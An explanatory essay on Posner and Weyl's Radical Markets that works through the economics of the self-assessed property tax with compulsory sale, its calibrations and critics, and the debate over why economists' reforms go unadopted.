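# Radical Markets, quadratic voting, self-assessed property taxes, and why economists' reforms go unadopted

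## The book, the claim, and the economics behind them

*Radical Markets*, by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, proposes rebuilding property, voting and several other institutions around auctions and prices. Princeton University Press published it in May 2018. Posner teaches law at the University of Chicago, and Weyl was then an economist at Microsoft Research. They wrote about rich countries, especially the United States, where they saw inequality rising and growth slowing. They blamed both on market power, the ability of a company or person to move prices in their own favor.

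In *Why Markets?*, the legal theorist Hanoch Dagan (2019) followed this diagnosis through its two main applications, ownership and voting. In both, power over a decision can end up with people to whom it matters little. Most assets are one of a kind, so the owner of a plot of land faces no competitor selling the same thing. The owner can refuse to sell, or name an inflated price, even when somebody else would put the land to better use. Posner and Weyl therefore called their first chapter "Property Is Monopoly" and their preface "The Auction Will Set You Free". The defect they see in majority voting is that a ballot records only yes, no or indifference, so fifty-one people who barely care can defeat forty-nine who care a great deal.

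Posner and Weyl made five proposals, one per chapter. A common ownership self-assessed tax (COST) would require owners to declare a price for each thing they own, pay tax on it, and sell to anyone who offers that price. Quadratic voting would let people cast extra votes on the questions they care about, at a cost that rises with the square of the number of votes. Technology companies would pay people for the data they now give away. The other two concern migration and the stock market.

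Under the Visas between Individuals Program, any citizen could sponsor a foreign worker and bargain for a share of what the worker gained by moving. Weyl told Quartz that he wanted working-class people to receive more of the benefits of migration, and that this would build a coalition for much more migration. The sponsor would have to arrange health insurance, support a migrant who found no work and pay a fine if the migrant disappeared, according to passages of the book quoted in a hostile review, *Radical Markets?*. Tim Barker, in Dissent's *Crisis Cranks*, objected that minimum-wage laws would not cover these workers and called the proposal "chillily inhuman".

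The antitrust proposal concerns institutional investors, fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard that together hold about a quarter of the American stock market. Posner and Weyl argued that because the same few managers own large stakes in companies that are supposed to be rivals, the managers have no interest in seeing those companies compete. Under the proposal, an investor that held shares in more than one firm in an oligopoly (an industry with only a few sellers) and took part in running them could own no more than 1% of that market. BlackRock could therefore buy any amount of United Airlines if it owned no shares in Delta.

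Weyl has since criticized both ideas. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (2020), he conceded that individual sponsors would have to rely on matching and vetting services, and that employers and investors might well capture the gains from migration again. He also wrote that the antitrust chapter had almost completely ignored economies of scale, which are a large part of why dominant firms exist.

### The economic terms

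Economists usually begin an argument for reform by pointing to a market failure, a case in which people trading freely in their own interest leave a possible gain untaken. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, name externalities (effects on people outside the deal), public goods, monopoly and imperfect competition as the usual kinds. In a well-worn example, an apple farmer's blossom feeds a neighbor's bees. The beekeeper pays nothing for it, so the farmer ignores the extra honey when deciding how many trees to plant, and plants too few. Truth on the Market's *The Virtues and Pitfalls of Economic Models* (2021) quotes the economist James Meade on this point but describes the underinvestment only as alleged. That caution is fair, because the farmer and the beekeeper could remove the failure themselves by signing a contract for the nectar.

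A public good is something that one person can enjoy without using it up for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from it. The roof of an apartment building is a small example. Suppose ten owners share a roof that needs a $10,000 repair, and each would gain $1,600 from the repair. It is worth $16,000 in total, but no owner would pay for it alone, and each does best if the other nine pay. Holding back in the hope that others will pay is called free riding. A group has a collective action problem when all its members would gain from a joint effort, but each would gain more by leaving the effort to the rest.

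Suppose the ground-floor owner, who never gets wet, values the repair at only $200. Each of the ten owners pays $1,000, so the other nine each gain $600 and he loses $800. Total welfare rises by $4,600, but this is not a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. It would become one if each of the nine gave him $100, leaving them $500 ahead and him $100 ahead. Reformers often promise the larger total and leave out the payment, so a person who resists a reform may understand it well and expect to lose from it.

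Economists define rent as income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Land is the classic source. According to Barker, the journalist Henry George, whom Posner and Weyl drew on, heard in 1870 that empty land near Oakland was selling for $1,000 an acre, and concluded that landlords were charging for something they had done nothing to create. Legal privileges can also create rent. If a taxi driver would work for $150 a day, and a cap on licenses raises the day's earnings to $250, the extra $100 is rent. License holders then have a reason to spend money defending the cap.

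Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested choices produce a chosen social result. Parents use it when they have one child cut the cake and the other pick the first slice. The first child cuts evenly to avoid being left with the smaller slice, so the parent doesn't need to measure anything. The COST and quadratic voting are more elaborate rules of this kind. Both assume that each participant cares only about the outcome at hand and their own money, and not about what friends or colleagues end up with. Weyl came to regard this assumption as a serious weakness.

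### The obstruction claim

Posner and Weyl blame the present predicament largely on bad thinking, which Dagan summarizes as a failure of ideas. Nicholas Geiser, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, identified the supposed mistake as the assumption, shared by left and right, that markets require private ownership. Posner and Weyl expected resistance and wanted to begin with small trials. They wrote that such a sweeping agenda "faces enormous barriers to its adoption", in a passage quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market*. Still, a book of new designs makes most sense if a shortage of designs is part of the problem.

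The obstruction claim is that good policies go unadopted mainly because of lobbying and failures of collective action, not because good options are unknown. Patri Friedman, an advocate of founding new countries at sea, stated it bluntly in a post for the blog A Thousand Nations (2010). He was responding to the journalist Megan McArdle, who had just argued for abolishing the corporate income tax. Friedman called her piece sensible but complained that she argued as if nobody had yet explained the better policy, when public choice theory, the economic study of politics, had already shown why democracies favor concentrated interests over dispersed ones. In the text that Isegoria reprinted, he wrote that the world is not one that "mainly suffers bad policies due to lack of ideas about better ones", and he blamed "system and meta-system level incentives".

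Other economists doubt that politics explains so much. In *The Tyranny of Political Economy*, published by Project Syndicate, Dani Rodrik warned that a fixation on vested interests diverts attention from what policy analysis can contribute, and argued that "the poverty of our ideas" also limits change.

Friedman's view bundles together four premises, and each could fail while the others stand:

1. Somebody already knows of a better option than the present policy.
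2. That option really is better, once its effects on politics count too.
3. Governments have not adopted it.
4. The cause is lobbying or failed collective action.

Most of the dispute is over the cause, because at least five other things could produce the same inaction:

- Voters do not know about the option, or do not know what it would do.
- Officials do not know.
- Somebody in the responsible office knows, and the office does not act on it.
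- People understand the option and disagree about values.
- The option is flawed, and those who turned it down were right.

The reception of *Radical Markets* illustrates several explanations for why economists' reforms go unadopted. Dagan allowed that the proposals might raise welfare as promised, but he still rejected some of them because he thinks markets should serve people's autonomy first. More information would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values. Weyl, who helped design the proposals, admitted flaws in their design in a 2020 essay. Barker thought none of the five proposals had any chance of passing soon, for differing reasons. He thought the rule for institutional investors would challenge corporate power, which fits the claim that powerful interests block reform. That claim fits the more ambitious schemes much less well, because he thought they would need a profound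 shift in American public opinion, which favors secure property.

Alan Blinder, an economist and former member of the US Federal Reserve's board, also mixes the causes. His "lamppost theory" holds that politicians use economics as a drunk uses a lamppost, for support and not light. In *The Lamppost Theory of Economic Policy* (2020), he noted that economists prize efficiency while voters care about fairness, and that politicians prefer policies that sound good, often serve narrow interests, and do not look far ahead. Of these, only serving narrow interests is plainly obstruction in Friedman's sense. In the IMF's *Worlds Apart* (2026), Blinder estimates that the policy phase of a new American presidency rarely lasts more than 12 to 18 months. Such short horizons are harder to classify. A reform that pays off after the next election may fail because voters cannot yet see the benefit, which is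 a kind of ignorance, or because nobody can bind the next government to keep it, which is a failed bargain.

Causes can also work jointly. In a 2009 post, David Friedman, Patri's father, compared democracy to a microscope with two controls (Friedman). Majority voting is the coarse control, because voters know that a single vote hardly matters and so don't bother to inform themselves. Lobbying is the fine control. On this view, a tariff on imported cars survives both because the industry lobbies for it and because few voters notice. It is more useful to ask whether the tariff would have survived if one of these causes had been absent than to ask which one is "the" cause.

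### What would count as evidence

The premise that somebody already knew of a better option leaves open whether voters or ministers knew. Supporting it would take a dated proposal, detailed enough to enact, with broad agreement among specialists or a successful trial behind it. Divided experts, or experts who confidently recommended something that later failed, would count against it. Central planning is the awkward case. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson dismissed ignorance as an explanation of poverty because well-meaning leaders "would quickly learn" which policies work. An anonymous reviewer for Astral Codex Ten (2023) answered that, until quite late, some distinguished Western economists had thought planning was a plausible way for a country to get rich.

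It takes longer to establish whether the option is better, because a policy can work economically and still do harm through its effects on politics. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of a trade union that uses monopoly power to raise its members' wages. Curbing that power removes a market failure, but it may also weaken the union, since workers join partly for the higher wages. Unions in western Europe helped to bring about democracy and funded parties that offset the influence of business. Weakening them may hand later decisions to groups that were already dominant, and those decisions may waste more than the union did. The best support would therefore come from places that adopted the option and still benefited from it years later, after any shift in political power had had time to show. Repeal, capture by insiders or large unpredicted losses would be evidence against it. So would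 a finding that only the total gain was positive, if the person making the claim had promised a gain for everyone.

Anyone can check the statute book to see whether a reform has been adopted, but judging non-adoption is still difficult for two reasons. A list of neglected ideas omits the ones governments took up, so it cannot show how common neglect is. Whether a reform counts as unadopted also depends on when one looks. *Economic Ideas and Challenges on the Policy Shelf* recounts that Ronald Coase proposed auctioning radio spectrum licenses in 1959 and that the idea took effect in 1993. An observer in 1980 would have counted it as a blocked reform. The same chapter offers two explanations for why economists' ideas wait so long, and neither is lobbying. Either no crisis forced the ideas on policymakers' attention, or the ideas were impractical or wrongheaded.

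The best evidence of why a reform goes unadopted comes from cases where one factor changes and the others stay the same. If a reform passes soon after its opponents lose power or receive compensation, and nobody has learned anything new about its merits, that favors the obstruction claim. So do records showing that officials understood and wanted a reform but dropped it under pressure from a group with rents to protect. If a reform passes after a trial or a publicity campaign, while its opponents are as strong as before, ignorance was probably the obstacle. A reform that stalls without organized opposition suggests inertia in the responsible office or a flaw in the reform. If well-informed voters who would lose nothing from a reform still reject it, the most likely explanation is a difference over values.

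Blinder (2024) quotes the economist George Stigler's 1976 remark that economists have "a minor and scarcely detectable influence" on their societies, and thinks Stigler exaggerated but had a point. Low influence alone tells us very little about its cause, because powerful lobbies, inattentive voters or bad advice would each produce it.

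## How a self-assessed tax with compulsory sale works

The COST is meant to overcome holdout, the usual term for owners refusing to sell or demanding inflated prices. Suppose a developer needs ten adjoining plots for a project worth $3 million. Each plot is worth $200,000 to the family that owns it, so the project would create $1 million of new value. If each family asks for $350,000, hoping for a large share of the gain, the total is $3.5 million and the developer gives up. A price of $250,000 a plot would have left all ten families and the developer better off.

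### Ownership as monopoly

In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner and Weyl (2017) argued that the same thing happens, less visibly, in almost every sale. An owner does not know the most a buyer would pay, so she asks for more than the least she would accept and risks losing a buyer who would have paid something in between. A company with no competitors sets its prices the same way. The article's title is a line written in 1879 by William Stanley Jevons, a founder of modern economics.

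The mathematical support comes from a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. It covers a sale between one owner, who is free to refuse, and one buyer, when neither can be certain that the buyer values the asset more. No way of bargaining will then transfer the asset every time the buyer does value it more. Whoever names the price has a reason to hold out for a better deal, a seller by asking for more than the asset is worth to them and a buyer by offering less, so some sales that would benefit both fail. Posner and Weyl concluded that an efficient market economy is "impossible in the presence of private ownership". That is right only if "efficient" means perfectly efficient, and the theorem does not measure how much is lost.

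The loss depends on how many close substitutes a property has. The legal scholar Thomas Merrill held that "monopolies are troubling only when they confer market power", a view Posner and Weyl quote and reject. Jevons was closer to Merrill than the borrowed title suggests. In *Ownership of the Means of Production*, Weyl and Zhang (2016) quote what he wrote after his famous line, that once several people own property of exactly the same kind, "monopoly is limited by competition". They also cite Bradley Larsen's study of used-car auctions, where hidden information left the result only 2% to 4% below the best achievable. The loss can be larger for a plot in the middle of a building site, which has no substitute.

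Common ownership would remove the problem, but it would discourage tenants from looking after their apartments. Suppose a city owned every apartment and auctioned one-year leases, a scheme based on William Vickrey's work on auctions. Each apartment would go to whoever valued it most that year, since the sitting tenant would have to outbid everyone else. But a tenant who paid to repaint would attract rival bidders, and would then have to pay more rent to stay the next year.

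### Harberger's rule

The economist Arnold Harberger proposed the rule behind the COST at a conference in Santiago, Chile, in December 1962. He wanted to help governments with weak institutions, which struggled to value property for tax. He suggested that owners should state the value themselves and be legally required to sell to anyone who offered that sum. An owner who understated the value would save on tax but might have to sell the property for less than it was worth. Economists often call this a Harberger tax. Later writers saw that it would also make property change hands more often, which the law professor Saul Levmore thought "perhaps unfortunate". Weyl and Zhang, who quote him, made faster turnover the purpose of the tax.

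In the form that Posner and Weyl gave it, the rule works like this:

1. The owner lists each possession in a public register, with a price.
2. The owner pays a fixed percentage of that price in tax each year.
3. Anyone may buy the possession at the listed price, and the owner cannot refuse.
4. The owner may change the price at any time, and the tax changes with it.
5. A buyer becomes the new owner, lists a new price and starts paying the tax.

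Owners could list things together when splitting them would destroy value. Posner and Weyl imagine a painting in three panels that are worth $1 million each separately but $10 million as a set. The owner would list only the set, so nobody could take the middle panel for $1 million. Others could take anything left off the register for nothing. The developer in the opening example could add up the ten listed prices without telling anybody about the project, then either buy all ten plots at once or look elsewhere.

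### The price an owner declares

Whether the rule works depends on the price that a self-interested owner would choose. Let *v* be what the asset is worth to her, *p* the price she declares and *t* the tax rate. Let S(*p*) be the chance that somebody turns up who is willing to pay *p*. She keeps the asset with chance 1 − S(*p*), receives *p* with chance S(*p*), and pays the tax either way. On average she ends up with

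(1 − S(*p*))*v* + S(*p*)*p* − *tp*

which is the same as

(1 − *t*)*v* + (*p* − *v*)(S(*p*) − *t*).

Her declaration affects only the second part, which Weyl and Zhang interpret as a pair of trades at one price. The owner sells a share S(*p*) of the asset to buyers and buys a share *t* back from the government. She wants a high price if she sells more than she buys, and a low one if she sells less.

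Suppose the tax rate equals S(*v*), the chance that a buyer values the asset more than the owner does. Declaring a price *p* instead of her true value *v* changes her expected payoff by *p* − *v* times the difference between the chance of a sale at *p* and the tax rate. If she declares more than *v*, *p* − *v* is positive but the chance of a sale falls below the tax rate, so she loses. If she declares less, both signs flip and she loses again. She therefore does best by declaring her true value. If the tax rate is below S(*v*), she is a net seller at her true value and declares more than that. If it is above S(*v*), she declares less.

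To put numbers on this, take a plot worth 60 to its owner, in thousands of dollars, and one possible buyer whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance of a sale at price *p* is then 1 − *p*/100, and the owner wants to make (*p* − 60)(1 − *p*/100 − *t*) as large as possible. This expression is zero at *p* = 60 and at *p* = 100 − 100*t*, and it peaks halfway between them, so

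*p* = 80 − 50*t*.

With no tax she asks for 80 and turns away any buyer whose value lies between 60 and 80. One buyer in five falls in that range and on average values the plot at 10 more than she does, so the expected loss is 2. At a tax of 0.2 she lowers her price to 70. She then turns away one buyer in ten, with an average loss of 5, so the expected loss is 0.5. At 0.4 she declares exactly 60, her own value, and the expected loss is zero.

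The tax can also be too high. At 0.6 she declares 50, accepting the risk of selling to somebody who values the plot less than she does in order to lower her tax bill. No single rate suits every owner. A second owner who values the same plot at 90 would ask for 95 with no tax, at an expected loss of about 0.1. Under the 0.4 tax that is ideal for the first owner, the second owner would declare 75, and the expected loss would rise to about 1.1.

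### The cost to improvements

An owner who adds $1,000 to the value of her plot, for herself and for any buyer, will raise her declared price by $1,000. At a tax rate of *t*, her tax rises by $1,000 times *t*, so she keeps only 1 − *t* of the value she added. Posner and Weyl give the example of an improvement that costs $75,000 and adds $100,000 in value. With a 30% tax, the owner would keep only $70,000, so she would not make the improvement even though it adds more value than it costs. With a 10% tax, she would keep $90,000 and go ahead.

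Suppose an improvement worth *x* costs *x*²/2, again in thousands of dollars, so that each further step costs more than the one before. The best size is *x* = 1, which adds $1,000 for $500. An owner who keeps only 1 − *t* of the benefit stops at *x* = 1 − *t*, and the value lost is *t*²/2. At a tax of 0.4 that comes to $80, which is small beside the $2,000 lost to overpricing without a tax. A property usually needs more than one job done, however. With twenty-five jobs of this kind, the two losses are of similar size:

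| Tax rate | Declared price | Chance of sale | Loss from the wrong owner | Loss from missed improvements | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 40% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The moderate tax works best because each loss grows with the square of the distortion that causes it. A small tax enables a sale to a buyer who values the plot at nearly 80 when the owner values it at 60, and it discourages only improvements that were barely worth making. When the tax is near 0.4, the last sales gained are worth almost nothing, while the improvements lost are valuable. Posner and Weyl calculate that a tax at a third of the turnover rate achieves five-ninths of the gain in allocative efficiency for one-ninth of the loss in investment efficiency.

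The example has only one period. An annual tax discourages slow improvements more, because the owner pays extra tax every year while waiting for the benefit. In Weyl and Zhang's model, an improvement that pays off after *n* years is worth only (1 − *t*) to the power *n* + 1 of its full value to the owner. For a ten-year wait, that is 76% at a tax of 2.5% and 45% at a tax of 7%. The owner also makes fewer improvements that only she values, such as a mural of her children, but only because she is more likely to sell, which makes it sensible to do less.

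### Weyl and Zhang's estimates

The best tax rate in the example was still 20% after accounting for improvements, largely because four in ten buyers valued the plot more than its owner did. Real assets change hands much less often. To find realistic rates, Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang, then at Stanford's business school, modeled a license that passes along a chain of owners. Each year the owner declares a price and pays the tax, and one new buyer either buys at that price or leaves. Owners tend to get less out of the asset over time, so eventually someone else should own it. Weyl and Zhang assumed that everyone can see every improvement and that nobody is averse to risk.

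The 2016 draft sets the inputs to resemble real markets. Buyers' willingness to pay has a standard deviation equal to 20% of its average, close to what other economists had found in auctions of oil-drilling rights and highway contracts. Without a tax, 5% of assets change hands each year, the same rate as for manufacturing plants. Improvements make up 40% of an asset's value and lose 15% of their value each year. A tax of about 7% would be best if only allocation mattered. When improvements are also counted, the best rate falls to 3.5%, which raises the total value the asset produces by 4.1%.

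Because the inputs are uncertain, Weyl and Zhang also varied them. In the table, "gradual" means an owner's value for the asset declines bit by bit, and "sudden" means it can also drop to nothing at once, as when a family has to move.

| How owners' values fall | Improvements as share of value | Best annual tax | Gain at best tax | Gain at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10% | 6.3% | 7.38% | 5.96% |
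| Gradual | 40% | 3.5% | 4.09% | 3.87% |
| Gradual | 70% | 2.0% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| Sudden | 40% | 2.9% | 2.69% | 2.68% |

They recommended a tax of half the observed turnover rate, or 2.5% for an asset that changes hands once in twenty years. This low rate forgoes little of the possible gain if the best rate is higher, and it produced a gain in every case they tried. They estimated that extending the tax to all capital in the economy would produce a gain of about 1% of gross domestic product a year. That estimate is a large extrapolation, because it takes a model built for licenses and applies it to homes and personal belongings, which they considered less suitable for the tax.

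None of these estimates appears in the later version of the work. In the January 2018 revision of Weyl and Zhang's *Depreciating Licenses* (2016), shortly before the book came out, license holders still announced a price and paid a percentage of it. By June 2021, the manuscript of *Depreciating Licenses* (2021) had switched to a regular auction and dropped the calibration. The holder's stake in the license shrinks by a fraction *t* before each auction. A holder who wins pays *t* times the second-highest bid to keep the license, and one who loses receives the remaining 1 − *t* of that bid from the buyer. The journal version, *Depreciating Licenses* (2022), is about licenses for natural resources such as radio spectrum and fishing rights.

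The change matters when quoting a rate, because the same rate lowers the holder's bid in the auction less than it lowers her price under the self-assessed tax. Her auction fee depends on a rival's bid, so she has less reason to keep her own bid low. For the plot worth 60, a rate of 0.4 would bring her bid down only to 75, while the self-assessed tax would bring her price down to 60. But the auction never pushes her bid below her true value, and it has the same effect on improvements as the tax.

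The 2021 manuscript has one numerical example, in which the best rate is about 34% per auction and the gain is around 2%. Weyl and Zhang call these numbers illustrative. They cannot confirm or refute the earlier 2.5% and 4%, because the example uses made-up inputs and its rate applies to each auction, not each year. The manuscript also proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best rate lies strictly between zero and 100%. The claim that some depreciation is better than none therefore has much better support than any particular figure for the gain. But the proof applies to a model that leaves out the government's cost of running the auctions, and a small gain might not cover that cost.

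The manuscript also describes a scheme that would, in theory, get both allocation and investment exactly right. The government would charge the buyer what the asset was worth to the seller, and pay the seller what it was worth to the buyer. The government would lose money on every sale, and the buyer and seller could agree to exaggerate the buyer's value and share the extra subsidy.

### From licenses to a tax on all wealth

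Radio spectrum was the first target for the new license. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017), in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, suggested an annual fee of 10% to 20% of the license's self-assessed value for a band that the US government was about to open to new users. At 10%, a company that valued its license at $10 million would pay $1 million a year and have to sell to anyone offering $10 million. Under the rule that the fee rate should be half the turnover rate, this range would suit licenses that changed hands every two and a half to five years.

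The book goes much further, with a tax of about 7% a year on nearly everything people own. *Book Review*, a critical post on the GreaterWrong website, quotes the book's reasoning that for typical assets "turnover once every fourteen years is reasonable", which works out to about 7% a year. The reviewer points out that this sets the tax at the full turnover rate, which is best for allocation but sacrifices investment. Half the turnover rate would be 3.5%.

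Posner and Weyl had defended the higher rate in their 2017 article. They accepted 2.5% as nearly the best rate if only allocation and investment counted, but argued that the revenue would also do good by paying for public goods or replacing more harmful taxes. They added that neighbors, workers and voters also affect what property is worth, and would have more reason to protect its value if they shared in the revenue. This last argument is weak if every resident receives an equal payment, because one person's share of any improvement would be tiny, although the payment might still change how people vote.

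Posner and Weyl say that Weyl and Zhang found turnover of roughly 7% a year for business assets. The December 2016 draft gives 5% for manufacturing plants, and 7% is the best tax rate in the model when investment is ignored. The draft also reports that a 5% tax already causes very small losses in some extreme cases. The argument for 7% therefore depends on benefits from the revenue, which the model does not include.

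The tax would raise an estimated 20% or so of national income, according to *Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's Radical Markets aims to fix inequality*, a Quartz interview about the book. The review *Radical Markets?* says half of the revenue would replace existing taxes on capital, corporations, property and inheritance and close the government's deficit. The other half would go to residents in equal payments of about $5,300 a year, or about $21,000 for a family of four.

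Much of this money would come out of the price of existing property. Suppose a building earns $5,000 a year and investors want a 5% return, so it sells for $100,000. If the buyer must also pay 7% of the price in tax each year, the building has to earn 12% of its price, and the price falls to about $41,700. The tax then takes about $2,900 of the $5,000, which agrees with Posner and Weyl's estimate that a 7% tax would collect about 60% of income from capital. With a 2.5% tax, the price would fall by a third. In the book, as quoted in *Book Review*, Posner and Weyl expect prices to fall by a third to two-thirds and say that a modest $600,000 house in San Francisco or Boston could end up at $200,000.

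The fall in prices also changes how heavy the tax looks. *Radical Markets?* calculates that a family worth $2 million would pay $140,000 a year. If the value of its property halved, the bill would fall to $70,000, but the family would also have lost $1 million of wealth.

Buyers of new licenses have little reason to object to the fall in price, because they know about the fee and bid less at the start. In Weyl and Zhang's basic model, a higher rate reduces the initial sale price by more than it adds in fees, so the government gains no revenue overall. A tax on existing homes and businesses does raise new money, because the present owners bought at the old, higher prices and would bear the loss. Posner and Weyl list compensation for those owners as a possible use of the revenue, but it would leave that much less for the dividend and the tax cuts.

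## Which assets suit compulsory sale, and what has been tried

David Henderson, an economist who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, liked quadratic voting but called the property proposal "horrific". As an example, he applied the tax to his own house, worth about $900,000, where he and his wife had lived for 32 years and raised their children. If he declared that value under a 7% tax, he would owe $63,000 a year, and anyone who paid the declared price could make him leave. He would probably declare $1 million to be safer, which would raise his tax to $70,000.

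Henderson's bill would be lower than calculated because the tax would cause house prices to fall. At the 5% return assumed earlier, his house would be worth about $375,000 and the bill would be about $26,000 a year. He would still have lost more than half the value of his house, and a neighbor with a $600,000 mortgage would owe far more than her house was worth. The lower bill also wouldn't address his main complaint, which is about security.

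Posner and Weyl reply that few people are fully secure now. Nearly 40% of American families rent, lenders can seize the homes of borrowers who miss payments, and governments can use eminent domain to force owners to sell land for public use. Lower house prices would let some renters buy. Posner and Weyl would also give owners a few months to move out. Alternatively, an owner could reserve a period of up to a year or two during which a buyer could claim the house at the current price but couldn't move in until the period ended.

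These delays would make a forced move less disruptive. The comparison with a mortgage is weaker, because a borrower who keeps up her payments can stay, while an owner under the COST could pay all her tax and still lose the house.

### Attachment, cash and the work of pricing

Posner and Weyl doubt that strong attachments to property are common, and they expect fewer as people share cars and other goods. They argue that someone who has spent years restoring a car already accepts a small risk of losing it to theft or a crash. By declaring a high price, she could make a forced sale just as unlikely, and a buyer would have to compensate her for the sentimental loss too. This works if some sum of money would make up for the loss. An owner who would refuse any offer has no true price to declare. She can only choose a figure high enough to deter buyers and pay tax on it every year, so the tax would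 be highest for the people who would suffer most from losing their property.

Owners who are short of cash have a harder problem. Suppose two neighbors would each need $500,000 to leave willingly, and declaring that sum costs $35,000 a year. One earns enough to pay this, but the other lives on a pension, can afford only $14,000, and so declares $200,000. A buyer who values the pensioner's house at $250,000 can take it, although she values it twice as highly. This is unfair to her and, by Posner and Weyl's standard, inefficient, because the house goes to someone who values it less.

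They suggest that private insurers could pay the tax in return for a share of the gain if the house were sold. They admit that this would work only for owners who accepted some chance of a sale, which would not help a pensioner who wants to stay.

Assets worth more together than apart cause less trouble, since owners may list them as a set. Posner and Weyl also deal with the opposite case, in which an owner mainly wants to keep at least one of several similar things. In their example, a collector has the last two bottles of a rare wine. She would sell either one for $10,000 but would then want $100,000 for the other. She could list one bottle at $15,000 and the pair at $120,000, and pay tax on $120,000.

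Letting owners choose how to bundle their assets can bring holdout back, however. If a railway needs a narrow strip of a farm, the farmer could list the strip only as part of the whole farm. Posner and Weyl expect most owners to avoid large bundles, because at a moderate tax rate they would gain from selling single items. That is true of owners who are fairly willing to sell, but a farmer determined to stay could use the bundle to deter buyers without paying any extra tax.

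Posner and Weyl consider a buyer who might want to do harm, such as a rich person who torments an enemy by buying her jewelry. They reply that sentimental items rarely change hands and should carry a very low tax, so owners could protect them cheaply by declaring a high price. At a rate of, say, 0.1%, declaring a ring at $50,000 would cost $50 a year. Protection would cost businesses more. Suppose a company owns a machine that costs $100,000 to replace, but losing it suddenly would stop production and cost $1 million. To be safe from a rival, the company must include the $1 million in its declared price or list the machine together with the whole factory. If it declares the higher price, it pays tax every year on the damage a rival could do, which it does not have to do today.

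Owners would also have to keep their prices up to date. Posner and Weyl propose an app that suggests prices, and they point out that small mistakes cost little. This holds in the earlier example of a plot worth $60,000 to its owner. At a tax rate of 0.2, her best price is $70,000, and an error of $5,000 in either direction costs her only $250 on average. But that owner knows what the plot is worth to her and how likely buyers are to turn up. In a rising market, a family that forgot to update its price could be forced to sell its home for less than the price of a similar one. A household with hundreds of possessions would also have to register them all.

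Many of those possessions give their owners hardly any monopoly power to correct. Henderson accepted that his house gave him a little market power, but said that it had close substitutes and that his car, stocks and bonds had closer ones. He called the chapter title "Property Is Monopoly" highly exaggerated. Posner and Weyl partly concede this by proposing low tax rates on things that many sellers offer, such as standard microwave ovens and high-grade corporate bonds. They also say that personal property is a very small part of the nation's capital. Taxing it would therefore gain little while creating most of the work.

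### Dagan's objection about freedom

Dagan, who puts autonomy before welfare, would reject the COST for homes. He argues that people need lasting control over some things to carry out the projects that make them who they are. In his view, such projects are different in kind from ordinary preferences, so a higher bid cannot outweigh them. The independence he wants to protect is "the authority to hold out", which the COST is designed to remove. He adds that people who want to treat their home as a mere asset can already do so by renting on a short lease, whereas the COST would take away the option of lasting control.

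Despite his objection, Dagan would accept the tax for what he calls "characterless assets", such as spectrum licenses and internet domain names. He also thinks many commercial owners are entitled only to the value of what they own, not to the thing itself.

In 2019, Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, then a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, replied in *A Crossroads, Not an Island* that Dagan had counted only the owner's freedom. They argued that the owner loses a little freedom because she must pay for complete security, while everyone else gains a share of the revenue and the chance to buy a home from which she could have excluded them. They give the example of a feudal society, where a COST on the lords' estates would give landless serfs a realistic chance of buying some land. They say that Dagan would have to agree this increased freedom overall, and that he offers no way of measuring freedom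 that would show why a modern home is different.

They also argue that people become individuals through the particular mix of communities they belong to, rather than in isolation, and that property should therefore belong partly to those communities.

The feudal example shows that protecting owners can leave other people less free, but it is a poor guide to modern housing, where the person forced out may be no richer than the buyer. Hitzig and Weyl also say academic studies suggest that the COST would benefit everybody or nearly everybody, but the work they cite, Weyl and Zhang's model of licenses, does not establish this for existing homes, whose owners would take a large loss when prices fell. If communities make people who they are, forced sales are worrying, because a family that has to leave its house may also lose its neighbors, school and church. Hitzig and Weyl concede that the book's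 plan for sharing the revenue fits real communities poorly.

### Sorting the assets

Robin Hanson, an economist who also designs new institutions, was much friendlier to the idea. He thought the COST was the best of the book's five proposals and was willing to use it for property that is public and easy to observe, such as land and patents. He was not ready to extend it to furniture and other hidden possessions, because nobody had worked out how to prevent damage before the handover or how buyers could inspect things without invading the owner's privacy. He also wanted limits on bundling. He thought a tax on people's labor, which Posner and Weyl had raised as a distant possibility, needed much more basic work.

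Taken together, the objections sort the main kinds of asset as follows:

| Asset | What compulsory sale could gain | Objections that bite |
|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | New services could assemble licenses held by many companies | Equipment tied to the license; losses to existing holders |
| Land without buildings | Developers could assemble large sites | Losses to existing owners; weak price discipline when one buyer needs many plots |
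| Company shares | Takeovers could be quicker and cheaper | Close substitutes for small holdings; one shareholder's price hardly affects a takeover |
| Homes | Sites and houses could move to people who value them more | Security, attachment, lack of cash, the work of pricing |
| Heirlooms | Very little, since they should rarely change hands | Attachment, spite, sudden changes in what they are worth to the owner |

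Spectrum is the asset best suited to compulsory sale. A forced sale would not put anyone out of their home, and the government could attach the rule to new licenses without taking anything from existing holders. Posner and Weyl would let a broadcaster list its transmitter together with its license, because the transmitter would be nearly worthless without it. Geiser, in his review for the Independent Institute, pointed out that spectrum could instead be left open to everyone, with software and smart devices controlling access. That would also avoid holdout, because there would be no exclusive owner who could refuse to sell.

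Domain names are similar. DeltaComm, a small internet company, registered delta.com in 1993 and attracted confused customers looking for airline tickets. It could not agree on a price with Delta Air Lines and sold the name to a third company, Delta Financial. The airline sued and got the name in a settlement after about four years. Posner and Weyl argue that the sale would have taken a minute if the name had had a declared price.

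Company shares reveal a flaw in the mechanism itself. The rule encourages owners to declare what an asset is worth to them because asking for more makes a sale less likely. But a company can have thousands of shareholders, and one person's price barely changes the total price of a takeover. A shareholder therefore gains by declaring an ever higher price if she thinks the chance of a takeover is higher than the tax rate, and by declaring almost nothing if she thinks it is lower. Posner and Weyl acknowledge that the tax rate would have to be almost exactly right, and suggest letting shareholders settle some offers by quadratic vote instead.

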